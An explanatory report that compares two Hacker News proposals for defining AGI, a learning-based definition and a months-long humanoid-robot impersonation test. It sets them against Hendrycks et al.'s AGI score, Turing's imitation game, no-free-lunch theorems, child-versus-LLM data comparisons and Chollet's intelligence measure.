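# Defining AGI by learning any human skill from the same inputs, and testing it by passing as human in a humanoid robot

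## Two proposals for saying when a machine is an AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine whose abilities are as broad as a human's. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of thing, such as playing chess or transcribing speech. Researchers disagree about how broad an AGI's abilities must be. Some want it to do paid jobs, some want it to do well on the tests psychologists give to people, and others care mainly about how fast it learns something new. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) blame this confusion for published claims that AGI has already arrived.

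Two pseudonymous commenters on Hacker News, a site where programmers share links and argue about them, each gave a short answer to the question of when a machine is an AGI. They were commenting on a link to a new research paper, *A definition of AGI*, which a user posted on 26 October 2025.

In a one-sentence comment, UltraSane defines an AGI as an artificial system of any kind that "could learn any skill a human can by using the same inputs". This report calls that the learning definition. Because it says "could learn", a machine with no skills would qualify if it were able to acquire them.

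keepamovin, who wrote on 27 October, proposed an experiment instead. Put the AI in a humanoid robot and let a person spend time with it. If it convinces that person that it is human, keepamovin would consider it an AGI. Call this the robot test. It comes with three conditions. The experimenter has to control for appearance, presumably so that the judge does not simply notice plastic skin. The acquaintance has to last a couple of months, to control for what keepamovin calls "edgecases", which probably means the odd situations that an afternoon's conversation would never reach. And the machine has to "play human" even if it is smarter than one, because keepamovin thinks that dealing with something far smarter would distract the judge and hamper the assessment. keepamovin expected such a machine soon.

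### The definition they were answering

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as a system that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, led the paper's more than thirty authors. To make the definition measurable, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which classifies human mental abilities. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which scores rise and fall together.

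From this map Hendrycks and colleagues took ten domains:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing new long-term memories
- retrieving old ones
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each domain is worth ten points toward an "AGI Score" out of 100, where 100 means AGI. The score excludes motor skills and touch because it is meant to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. Graders work from published task descriptions rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system, but two graders may reach different totals.

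OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5's results were very uneven, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. A typical memory-storage task is to summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user showed the system the day before.

Adding up points like this lets a strength offset a weakness. One commenter on Hacker News pointed out that a machine with perfect marks on everything except speed would count as 90% of an AGI even if it took practically forever to answer. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem, writing that a system with a score of 90 and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

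*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes replacing the ordinary average with a score that penalizes weak domains more. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p, which gives the ordinary average at p = 1, the geometric mean at p = 0 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. The lower the exponent, the more a weak domain pulls down the result. For a system with two scores, 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50, the geometric mean 30 and the harmonic mean 18. Fourati averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1 to get the final score. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58 to 24 (Fourati's copy of the domain scores adds up to 58, not 57) and GPT-4's from 27 to 7.

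A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. The exact figure of 24 depends partly on how small that number is, but the score falls sharply regardless.

GPT-5's zero is relevant to both Hacker News proposals, although neither commenter mentions it. A system that cannot retain anything new will struggle to learn "any skill a human can". It would also struggle to pass as human for two months with the same person, who would expect it to remember last week. A system could score high in total on the ten domains and still fail both.

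They differ on workarounds, though. Hendrycks and colleagues give little credit for very long inputs or an attached search tool, which they call "capability contortions" that hide a missing ability. The judge in the robot test sees only behaviour, so a robot that looked up yesterday's conversation in a database would do as well as one that remembered it. The learning definition covers any artificial system, and a model together with its database is arguably one system.

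### Saying what AGI is, and finding out whether a machine has it

A necessary condition is one that a thing must meet to fall under a term. Having four sides is necessary for being a square, but it is not enough, since many four-sided figures are not squares. A sufficient condition is enough by itself. Any figure with four equal sides and a right angle at every corner is a square. In the strict sense that philosophers use, a definition gives conditions that are necessary and sufficient together, so the term covers everything that meets them and nothing else.

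An operational definition tells people what to do and what to observe in order to decide whether the term applies. Geologists rank the hardness of minerals in this way, by seeing which one scratches which. AI researchers have suggested many such procedures for AGI, and MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lines up four of them in apparent order of difficulty:

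1. A program fools half the judges in a 30-minute conversation that includes sound and pictures.
2. A robot walks into an unfamiliar American house and works out how to make coffee.
3. A robot enrols at a university, takes classes in the same way as human students and gets its degree.
4. AI programs show that they could take over economically important jobs. This is the "employment test" of Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, and the one that the post favours.

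The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a university test that already includes most of the learning definition. A robot student gets the same lectures and books as the other students, and earning the degree shows that it learned from them. UltraSane's definition doesn't require a university and covers every human skill.

MIRI's post also warns that the tasks in procedures of this kind may seem to need general intelligence only because nobody has yet found an easier way to do them. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Machines later beat the best human players, yet the 2013 post still put AGI several decades away. Google's driverless car relied partly on very precise road maps that the company had made in advance, a shortcut the post's author doubts he would have thought of in the 1960s.

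UltraSane's sentence has the form of a strict definition, under which a system is an AGI if and only if it could learn every human skill from the same inputs. But it gives no procedure for testing this. Nobody can test every skill, and "could" refers to training that for most skills will never take place. Finding one skill that people learn and the machine cannot would show that it is not an AGI, but a single failed attempt would not establish that the machine cannot learn the skill, since a different teacher might have succeeded. A long run of successes would only make it more likely that the machine could learn the next skill too.

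The robot test, by contrast, is a procedure with an observable result. keepamovin writes, "If it can do that, AGI", which makes passing a sufficient condition. keepamovin doesn't say what failure would mean, but a machine that fails might still have general ability. The test requires it to "play human", and a machine that can learn anything might still be a poor actor or be unwilling to act.

### The imitation game

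The robot test descends from a game that Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think. A man, a woman and an interrogator play it. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and asks them questions to work out which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. They type their replies so that their voices don't identify them. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the version best known today, the interrogator questions one human and one computer and has to say which is which. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a 1952 version in which each member of a jury questions a single hidden player, human or machine.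 Turing saw a risk that jurors who feared the embarrassment of being fooled might answer "machine" every time without properly considering it.

keepamovin's test is closest to the jury version, because the judge meets one candidate and has no second player to compare it with. Controlling for appearance does the job that typed replies did for Turing. The robot body is an addition, and an old one, since the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had already proposed a Total Turing Test that covers dealings with objects as well as words.

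*A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* follows the philosophers James Moor and Jack Copeland in arguing that Turing's game is not an operational definition of thinking. Many writers have read it as one, on which a machine thinks if and only if it does as well in the game as a human. Turing's own remarks support Moor and Copeland. In 1952, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports, he said that he did not want to define thinking, and he accepted that an intelligent machine might do badly in the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* gives the example of a machine that objects morally to lying, which would lose because it would answer truthfully if the interrogator asked whether it was a machine.

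Even on the side of success there is room for argument about how much a pass proves. A sufficient condition guarantees the conclusion, while evidence makes it more probable and can turn out to mislead. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sets out three readings of Turing:

- Behaviourists hold that there is nothing more to thinking than behaving as if one thinks, in which case a pass settles everything.
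- On Moor's inductive reading, a pass is evidence that the machine reproduces the relevant features of a thinking human's brain.
- On the response-dependence reading, a machine thinks if people in the game react to it as a thinker.

keepamovin's wording leans towards the inductive reading. The comment speaks of "assessing whether it's AGI", and worries that a too-clever machine would hamper the assessment. That worry makes sense only if the machine either has general intelligence or lacks it before the judge reaches a verdict. If so, the robot test is mostly a way of gathering evidence, and it needs something like the learning definition to say what the evidence is for.

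### Learning a task, or doing it

Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, sort existing definitions of AGI by whether the machine must be able to do tasks straight away or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. The tasks can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Both proposals fit fairly clearly into this scheme, alongside three better-known ones.

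| Proposal | Learn or do | Which tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Learning definition | Learn | Anything humans can do |
| Robot test | Do, plus whatever learning two months of company call for | Anything humans can do, so far as it comes up |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Mostly do; one domain in ten tests the storage of new memories | Anything humans can do, without physical skills |
| Nilsson's employment test | Do | Important things humans can do |
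| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Learn | Anything humans can do, plus useful tasks beyond them |

The last row is the goal that Goldfeder and colleagues propose in place of AGI. It resembles the learning definition but isn't limited to human ability. The system must become better than humans at anything they can do, and must also adapt to useful tasks they cannot do.

They hold that a good definition must be feasible, consistent and assessable, and they prefer to define AGI by learning rather than doing largely because learning is easier to assess. A definition based on learning comes with a natural measure, the speed at which the system picks up something new, while one based on doing needs an ever-growing set of benchmarks. UltraSane's sentence has only part of this advantage because it sets no time limit, so it accounts for speed only if "the same inputs" includes the same amount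 of practice. The robot test avoids the need for benchmarks by letting the judge make up tasks along the way, so the result depends on what one person thinks of trying in two months.

To be consistent, Goldfeder and colleagues would have to object to both proposals. They deny that human abilities are general in any meaningful sense, so in their view a definition that stops at what humans can do should not use the word "general". This is an objection to the name, since a machine that met UltraSane's condition would be just as capable if it were called something else. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that a field that misnames its goal is likely to aim too low.

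## Which skills, and which human

UltraSane's phrase "any skill a human can" doesn't specify which human. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human" is not a well-defined standard, because people differ in upbringing, education, culture and available tools. In Majumdar's view, calling a system an AGI means nothing until someone specifies which tasks count, how often each comes up, how to score performance, and how much time, memory and computing power the system may use.

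The learning definition can omit one of these, how often each skill comes up. It requires a machine to be able to learn every human skill, so failing to learn even a rare one disqualifies the machine. The others still need to be specified.

### Three readings of "a human"

Write M(s) for "the machine could learn skill s from the same inputs as a human". The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". The definition then changes with the human in question:

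- **A typical adult.** The machine could learn every skill that a typical adult could learn: ∀s [T(s) → M(s)], where T(s) means that a typical adult could learn s.
- **The best specialist in each field.** In every field f, the machine could learn to work as well as the best person in it: ∀f M(b(f)), where b(f) is that person's skill.
- **The union of everything any human has learned.** If even one person has learned a skill, the machine could learn it too: ∀s [(∃h H(h, s)) → M(s)], where H(h, s) means that human h has learned s.

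The union is the most demanding, because a skill counts if even one person has it. It includes everything the best specialists know and skills outside any recognised field, such as the whistles one shepherd uses with one dog. It is also probably the most natural reading of UltraSane's words, since people say that a human can run 100 metres in under ten seconds, although hardly anyone can. Taken literally, "can" also covers skills that nobody has learned yet, such as playing an instrument that someone will invent next year.

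A machine that met either of the two harder readings would not resemble any actual person. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, points out that a machine at least as good as humans at each skill would be much better than humans at many of them. Its alternative, "competitive with a human", would let a machine lack some human skills if it were superhuman at others. UltraSane's definition does not allow this, because it requires the machine to be able to learn "any" human skill.

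### Call-centre work, plumbing and the violin

What the machine has to achieve in call-centre work, plumbing or concert violin playing depends on how the definition is interpreted.

| Reading | Call centre | Plumbing | Violin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | Handles ordinary calls correctly | Does routine repairs that don't leak | Plays simple pieces, perhaps in an amateur orchestra |
| Best specialist | Matches the best agent | Matches the best plumber | Matches the best soloist |
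| Union | Also takes calls in every language that people speak | Also knows obsolete pipes and local methods | Also plays every regional style of fiddling |

Most adults could probably learn the call-centre job, and many could learn plumbing. Few would become concert soloists, even with years of lessons. So if "human" means a typical adult, the violin either comes off the list of skills or stays on it at a much lower standard.

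The definition also needs a time limit. Without one, a machine that took ten thousand years of lessons to learn the violin would still count as able to learn it. An obvious limit is the human's own learning time, which might be, for illustration, one month for a call-centre agent, four years for a plumber and fifteen for a violinist. Whether that limit means years or hours of practice depends on what counts as the same inputs.

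It also matters whether one system must have all three skills. The claim that the machine could learn any given skill through some course of training is weaker than the claim that a single course could teach it every skill. UltraSane's "could learn any skill" requires only the weaker claim, so engineers could train a fresh copy of the machine for each skill. On the figures above, three copies training in parallel would finish in fifteen years. A single system taking the courses one after another would need nineteen years and a month, and would have to retain the earlier skills while learning the later ones.

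A determined person might learn these three as well, but nobody could learn every skill that humans have. *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008) takes its examples of human work from a list of more than 1,500 jobs. At one month per job, 1,500 jobs would take 125 years to learn, and many of them take much longer. Unpaid skills would add to that time.

Giving each skill its own learner makes the comparison more favorable to humans. In its post, MIRI doubts that any single human could pass vocational exams for a long list of important jobs, but suggests that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime for each. Nobody can run that experiment on a person, but software is easy to copy. Because MIRI's guess is about unusually skilled people, it gives no reason to think that a typical adult would do as well.

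### The employment test, and definitions that most people would fail

Nilsson's employment test narrows "skills" to jobs. In a 2005 proposal quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, he proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can perform acceptably. His sample of jobs includes roofer's helper, dishwasher, paralegal, geographer and marriage counsellor. Performing a job acceptably is a much lower standard than matching the best specialist. The test also gives partial credit, so a machine that could do everything except play the violin would score very well on it but fail UltraSane's definition.

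Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was too hard. He replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since "After all, humans do all of those things." But no individual human does all of them, so his standard for "human-level" AI requires one machine to have the combined abilities of humans.

Nilsson's wording requires "AI programs", in the plural, to do the jobs, so a thousand single-purpose programs could meet it without any of them being general. Nilsson preferred general-purpose systems that people could teach. Others have put that preference into the definition: an AGI is a system that can learn to do any job a human could do. This is almost UltraSane's sentence with "job" in place of "skill". The change is practical because employers and licensing boards already set standards for jobs, and trainers know roughly how long each takes to learn. But it leaves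 out whatever people do without pay, like bringing up their own children. The list of jobs also needs a date, since Nilsson expected many of today's jobs to disappear, as making buggy whips did.

Some critics of demanding AGI definitions complain that they exclude most humans. They argue that if a machine must do whatever any human can do, it must do things that only a few exceptional people can do. Ordinary people would then fail the test, even though they are the standard example of general intelligence. Those who prefer the demanding definitions answer that exceptional people are responsible for most of what makes human intelligence important, so a definition that an average person could meet would leave most of that out.

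The complaint has less force against a definition based on learning, because a typical adult who can't mend a boiler could still learn to. It still applies to some skills, since most adults could not learn to be soloists. Strictly, UltraSane defines only *artificial* general intelligence and does not have to classify people at all. But on the union reading, a machine that learned everything as well as an average person does would not be an AGI, and it would be odd to deny that the machine had general intelligence while granting it to the person. The typical-adult reading avoids this problem but leaves out much of science and the arts. The best-specialist reading is more useful for a claim about when machines could take over research.

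### Are humans general?

Yann LeCun thinks all three readings start from a mistake. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said on a podcast that people are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, illustrate the point with Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. Carlsen is no match for the best chess programs, and it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that beats him. They conclude that he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. LeCun says this is because a brain lacks the memory to search through the branching possibilities of a game.

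On this account, evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as walking and seeing. People then defined "general" by the range of things they happen to do and treated themselves as the model of it. They overlook tasks outside that range because they can't perceive their own blind spots. For instance, some animals navigate by echolocation far better than humans can.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. He described both brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any step-by-step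 calculation. On chess, he found it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all.

Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing anything. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, to mean adapting to any computable task given enough resources. They say humans can do neither. Even if a brain were roughly a Turing machine, which they think is far from obvious, real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

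The objection to the Turing-machine argument seems right, and there is another reason to doubt the argument. Universality concerns what someone could program a machine to do, which is different from what the machine can learn. Nilsson's lecture slides quote Turing's remark that one universal machine is enough because the "office work" of programming replaces the engineering of a new machine for each job. An ordinary laptop is universal in that sense, apart from its limited memory, but it cannot learn plumbing by watching a plumber.

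None of this weakens UltraSane's definition much, because the definition uses humans to set a range of skills and doesn't need that range to cover everything. A machine only has to learn chess as well as people do, so Carlsen's weakness against computers is irrelevant. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is more useful here than his appeal to Turing machines. People who could never play like a chess engine have written chess engines. Programming is a human skill, so a machine that could learn every human skill could also build tools for many tasks that no human can do unaided.

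### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. Roughly, these theorems show that no learner does better than another on average across all possible tasks. If that applied to human skills, no machine could learn all of them well.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the idea with a bowl of oatmeal. Each morning for three days, you guess whether that day's bowl will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. There are eight possible histories, from TTT to NNN. A learning algorithm is a rule that gives a guess for each situation you might be in. There are seven situations (one before the first bowl, two before the second and four before the third), so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible rules. For example, one rule always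 guesses "tasty", and another guesses "tasty" on the first day and then whatever happened the day before.

| History | Errors of "always tasty" | Errors of "same as yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

Both rules get 12 of the 24 guesses wrong, as do the other 126 rules. Whatever has happened so far, today's bowl is tasty in half of the histories that remain possible, so either guess is right half the time. Each rule is always right in one history, wrong once in three, wrong twice in three, and wrong every day in one. The general theorems extend this reasoning to much larger problems.

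The result depends on counting all eight histories equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If every history is equally likely, a thousand tasty breakfasts in a row are no evidence that the next one will be tasty, so all learners are equally bad. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) calls such averaging "clearly silly", since the labels that people care about, such as "cat", do depend on what is in the picture.

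In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) says he never meant to recommend the equal weighting. But he warns that knowing some problems are more likely than others isn't enough to choose a learner. Performance depends on how well the learner fits the particular problems it will meet, so you also have to say something about those problems.

UltraSane's definition limits the skills to those that humans can learn. Whether the theorem still applies depends on which skills that set contains. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives an exact condition for search problems, in which an algorithm tries one option after another to find a good one. If all the problems in a set are equally likely, every search method performs equally well on average if and only if the set is "closed under permutation". This means that shuffling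 which option has which value, in any problem in the set, always produces a problem that is also in the set.

A prize is hidden in one of four boxes. If it could be in any of them, the set of possibilities is closed, and every order of opening the boxes takes 2.5 tries on average. If the prize is never in box four, some orders are better than others. Opening box four last takes 2 tries on average, while opening it first takes 3.

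Human skills seem to leave out some possible tasks. When a violinist's finger moves a little way up the string, the pitch rises a little. If the pitches were shuffled at random along the string, practising one note would not help with the next, and nobody plays an instrument like that. Igel and Toussaint proved their condition for search, so applying it to learning skills is only an analogy. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that the learning theorems also require a kind of symmetry among tasks, which human skills seem to lack.

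A weaker result holds without any averaging. For any learner whose conclusions depend only on its data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. In the oatmeal example, there is a history that your rule gets wrong every day, and a rule that always predicts that exact history gets it right every day. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) calls this the "absolute" form of the theorem. Every such learner therefore needs a prior, a leaning towards certain patterns before it sees any data, and that leaning will be wrong in some situations.

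Hansen (2017), in *Minimally Naturalistic Artificial Intelligence*, accepts this and recommends fitting general AI to human tasks and environments, even though it will then do very badly in some others. The learning definition allows this. Every skill on its list has been learned by some human brain, so each can be learned. This doesn't prove that a single design could learn them all, because brains differ, but the theorem gives no reason to think it couldn't.

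On the union reading, the list of skills has to exclude lucky successes and include only what a person can do reliably. If eight people each bet on a different oatmeal history, one of them will be right about every morning, whatever happens. Counting that as a skill would put all eight perfect predictions on the machine's list, and no machine could make them all from the same data.

Goldfeder and colleagues make a second argument from no-free-lunch, and this one bears on human skills. They argue that, with limited resources, a system that has to fold both proteins and laundry will probably fold proteins less well than a system that only folds proteins. This counts against requiring one machine to match the best specialist in every field at once, although they allow that a machine might manage this by dividing itself into specialised parts. The argument is much weaker if each skill can have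 its own copy of the machine, since the copy that learns the violin never has to learn plumbing.

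## What counts as the same inputs

Suppose a person and a machine take the same violin lessons, with the same teacher and the same hours of practice. Whether they have had the same inputs depends on when you start counting. UltraSane's definition doesn't say, and it allows at least three readings:

- **Same lessons.** The machine gets the instruction and practice that a human gets for the skill in question. Whatever it learned earlier is free.
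- **Same lifetime.** Everything the machine has ever learned from counts, and it may add up to no more than a human has experienced by the time they learn the skill.
- **Same total.** The count also includes what evolution put into the human genome, and whatever the machine has in place of that.

A large language model can meet the same-lessons condition while failing the same-lifetime one. Its makers first pretrain it, adjusting it to predict the next piece of text across much of the internet. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, a leading model can then often pick up a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once. A human programmer would read the same documentation, but the model has already been trained on the manuals of more similar tools than any programmer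 has time to read.

Comparisons that start at the first lesson can also overstate how efficiently people learn. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, notes that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo and Tesla have needed vastly more data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* answers that the teenager has had nearly two decades of pretraining. It cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game, which raised the time people needed to finish it from under two minutes to over twenty. Nobody is born knowing that keys open doors, so players must have learned at least some of the knowledge that normally helps them before they started the game.

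The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting under the post, accepts that the driving comparison is unfair but thinks a fair one would still favour people. He says nobody can take a general learning algorithm, let it spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, reading and watching YouTube, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. The post's author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied driving. Even if the author is right, this would not meet Byrnes's challenge, because two years is far more than 30 hours.

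### Words, pictures and genes

*Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate that children are exposed to between 2 and 7 million words a year. That makes 26 to 91 million by the age of 13, and researchers commonly round it up to 100 million. Llama 3.1, a model that Meta released in 2024, trained on 15 trillion tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. The ratio is

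15,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 150,000.

Llama 4 Scout was trained on 40 trillion tokens, about 400,000 times the 100 million words a child hears growing up. Comparing tokens with words exaggerates the gap a little. At four characters per token and six per word, including the space, 15 trillion tokens are 10 trillion words, or about 100,000 times what a child hears.

A child also takes in visual data. In 2024 Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has received some 57 times as much data through the optic nerves as a large text corpus contains. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* corrects his assumption that each optic nerve fibre carries 10 bytes a second, because measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest about 10 *bits*, an eighth as much. It also counts the second eye as adding only a fifth as much data as the first, because both eyes see largely the same scene.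 With a million fibres per eye and 200 million waking seconds by the age of 12, the total is 2,400 trillion bits.

Text can be measured in the same unit by assuming, as the post does, that each character carries about one bit of information. Storing a character takes more than one bit, but much of any text is predictable from what precedes it. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each holds at most two bits because it is one of four possibilities.

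| Input | Amount | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Words a child hears by about 13 | 100 million words | 0.0006 trillion |
| Human genome | 3 billion base pairs | 0.006 trillion at most |
| Text for Llama 3.1 | 15 trillion tokens | 60 trillion |
| Text for Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion tokens | 160 trillion |
| A child's visual input by 12 | 200 million waking seconds | 2,400 trillion |

Counting only words, Llama 3.1 has received 100,000 times as much data as the child. Counting vision as well, the child has received 40 times as much as Llama 3.1 and 15 times as much as Llama 4 Scout. The ratio reverses because the optic nerves deliver about 12 million bits a second, while the words a child hears average about three bits per waking second.

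But a bit from the retina probably carries much less useful information than a bit of text, since a child spends many hours looking at the same kitchen. Patel puts all of a person's sensory input up to adulthood at only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would again mean that the models had received far more data. The dispute is about how many tokens to count for each second of experience. On Patel's figures for waking life, 100 billion tokens is roughly 280 a second. For a 12-year-old's experience to match Llama 3.1's corpus, each waking second would have to count as 75,000 tokens. Byrnes adds that many leading models also train on pictures, which should be counted as part of the models' input.

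So the 150,000 is solid as a ratio of language to language, but nobody has a comparably solid figure for experience as a whole.

### Does pretraining stand in for evolution?

Under the same-total reading, a defender of the machine can try to set pretraining against evolution. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put the idea in a phrase in October 2025, in an essay that MarketNews reposted: "Pretraining is our crappy evolution." He meant that a network with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, has to get reasonable starting values from somewhere, and that nobody is going to run evolution again to find them. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

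1. A newborn's brain does not start from nothing, because evolution has shaped it.
2. The shaping used up an enormous amount of experience, since each ancestor's life was one trial.
3. A new neural network starts from random numbers, with no such history.
4. Pretraining gives the network what evolution gave the newborn.
5. A fair comparison therefore leaves out pretraining, just as it leaves out evolution, and counts only what each learner needs afterwards.

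The fourth step is the most open to dispute, and Patel argues against it from the size of the genome. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, which allows one byte per base pair, though at two bits each it is 0.75 gigabytes. Leading models take up terabytes, so the genome could not hold anything like a trained model's parameters. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings and goals for a learning process, and that the brain still does the equivalent of pretraining after birth. He had already put this to Karpathy in an interview. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a summary by the blogger thezvi, Karpathy agreed that DNA includes learning algorithms but said he was trying to build useful things, not animals.

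The size of the genome shows that evolution passes on something different from a trained network, but that inheritance could still be valuable. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2026 experiment in which Lee and colleagues first trained a language model on moving grid patterns generated by simple random rules. The model then learned ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from scratch. The patterns worked better than preliminary training on ten times as much web text. A short program can produce such patterns, so a useful head start could fit into a genome, though a 1.6-fold speed-up is far less than a 100,000-fold one.

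Perhaps evolution mainly supplied size. The brain has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, and bigger networks need less data. Patel's answer uses a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022. It gives a model's prediction error L from its number of parameters N and its training tokens D:

L = c + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here c is error that no amount of training removes, and A, B, a and b are constants. When developers divide a computing budget well between size and data, the second and third terms are roughly equal. An infinitely large network would make the second term zero, so the third could double without making the model worse. Since b is about 0.3, doubling the third term means cutting the data by a factor of 2^(1/0.3), or about ten. Patel estimates that people need thousands of times less data than models, so size alone can't explain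 the difference. The formula describes one family of networks, and extrapolating it to an infinitely large one is risky, but it would have to be wrong by a wide margin for size to be the explanation.

Patel also asks why a pretrained model still needs so much training to learn a new skill. If pretraining had made up for evolution, it should need little. Instead, AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, and a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem that a student would practise once or twice. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* replies that the companies have had little reason to use less data, because adding more text was usually cheaper than improving the training method. It cites EfficientZero V2, a system that learns to predict how a game will unfold and plans with those predictions. After about two hours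 of play per game, the system beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games. But on Private Eye, where points are rare and a player has to explore, it scored 100, compared with about 70,000 for a human. These results show that a system can learn some skills from little experience, but mostly in quick games with frequent rewards, which are a much narrower range of skills than UltraSane's definition covers.

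For that definition, the content of pretraining matters more than its size. The internet is full of plumbing manuals and violin tutorials, which teach skills that evolution did not put into the genome. In the interview, which Willison quotes on his weblog, Karpathy himself said that developers train models "by imitation of humans". Pretraining may replace some of what evolution did, but it also replaces what people learn in childhood and much of what they learn in trade school. If none of it counted as input, the machine could be trained in the very skills it is supposed to learn without that training being counted.

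### Chollet's formula

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposed a measure that avoids having to choose a starting line. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is roughly how much skill a learner gets out of what it starts with and what it goes through. Unlimited training or built-in knowledge can produce high skill in a system that has hardly any ability to cope with something new, so he insists on controlling for both. In simplified form the measure is

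intelligence = average over tasks of [ w × G ÷ (P + E) ]

The average runs over a stated range of tasks. The full version also averages over the different courses of training that could bring the learner to the required standard. The terms are:

- **w**, the value of reaching the required standard on the task. This lets some tasks matter more than others.
- **G**, generalisation difficulty. This is the share of the solution that the training doesn't give away. If the test only repeats the training examples, G is zero and the learner earns nothing for passing.
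- **P**, priors. This is the share of the solution that the learner already contains when training begins.
- **E**, experience. This is the relevant information that training supplies and the learner did not yet have, as a share of the solution.

Chollet measures the "solution" by the length of the shortest computer program that does the task to the required standard. Irrelevant text therefore adds nothing to E, regardless of its length.

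Suppose a child and a machine reach the same standard on a task with w = 1 and G = 0.6. The child starts with a tenth of the solution and gets another three tenths from lessons, so the score on Chollet's measure is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The machine starts with seven tenths and gets one tenth from lessons, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.75, half the child's score. On the same-lessons reading, the machine would look like the better learner because it needed only a third as much from its lessons.

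Pretraining adds to the denominator whether training is taken to start before or after it. If training starts with the first page of internet text, the text counts as experience (E). If it starts after pretraining, whatever the model retained from the text counts as a prior (P). The two totals can differ because E counts a fact each time the learner encounters it until the learner absorbs it, while P counts only what the learner retained. A learner that needs many repetitions to absorb a fact therefore scores higher if training is taken to start after pretraining.

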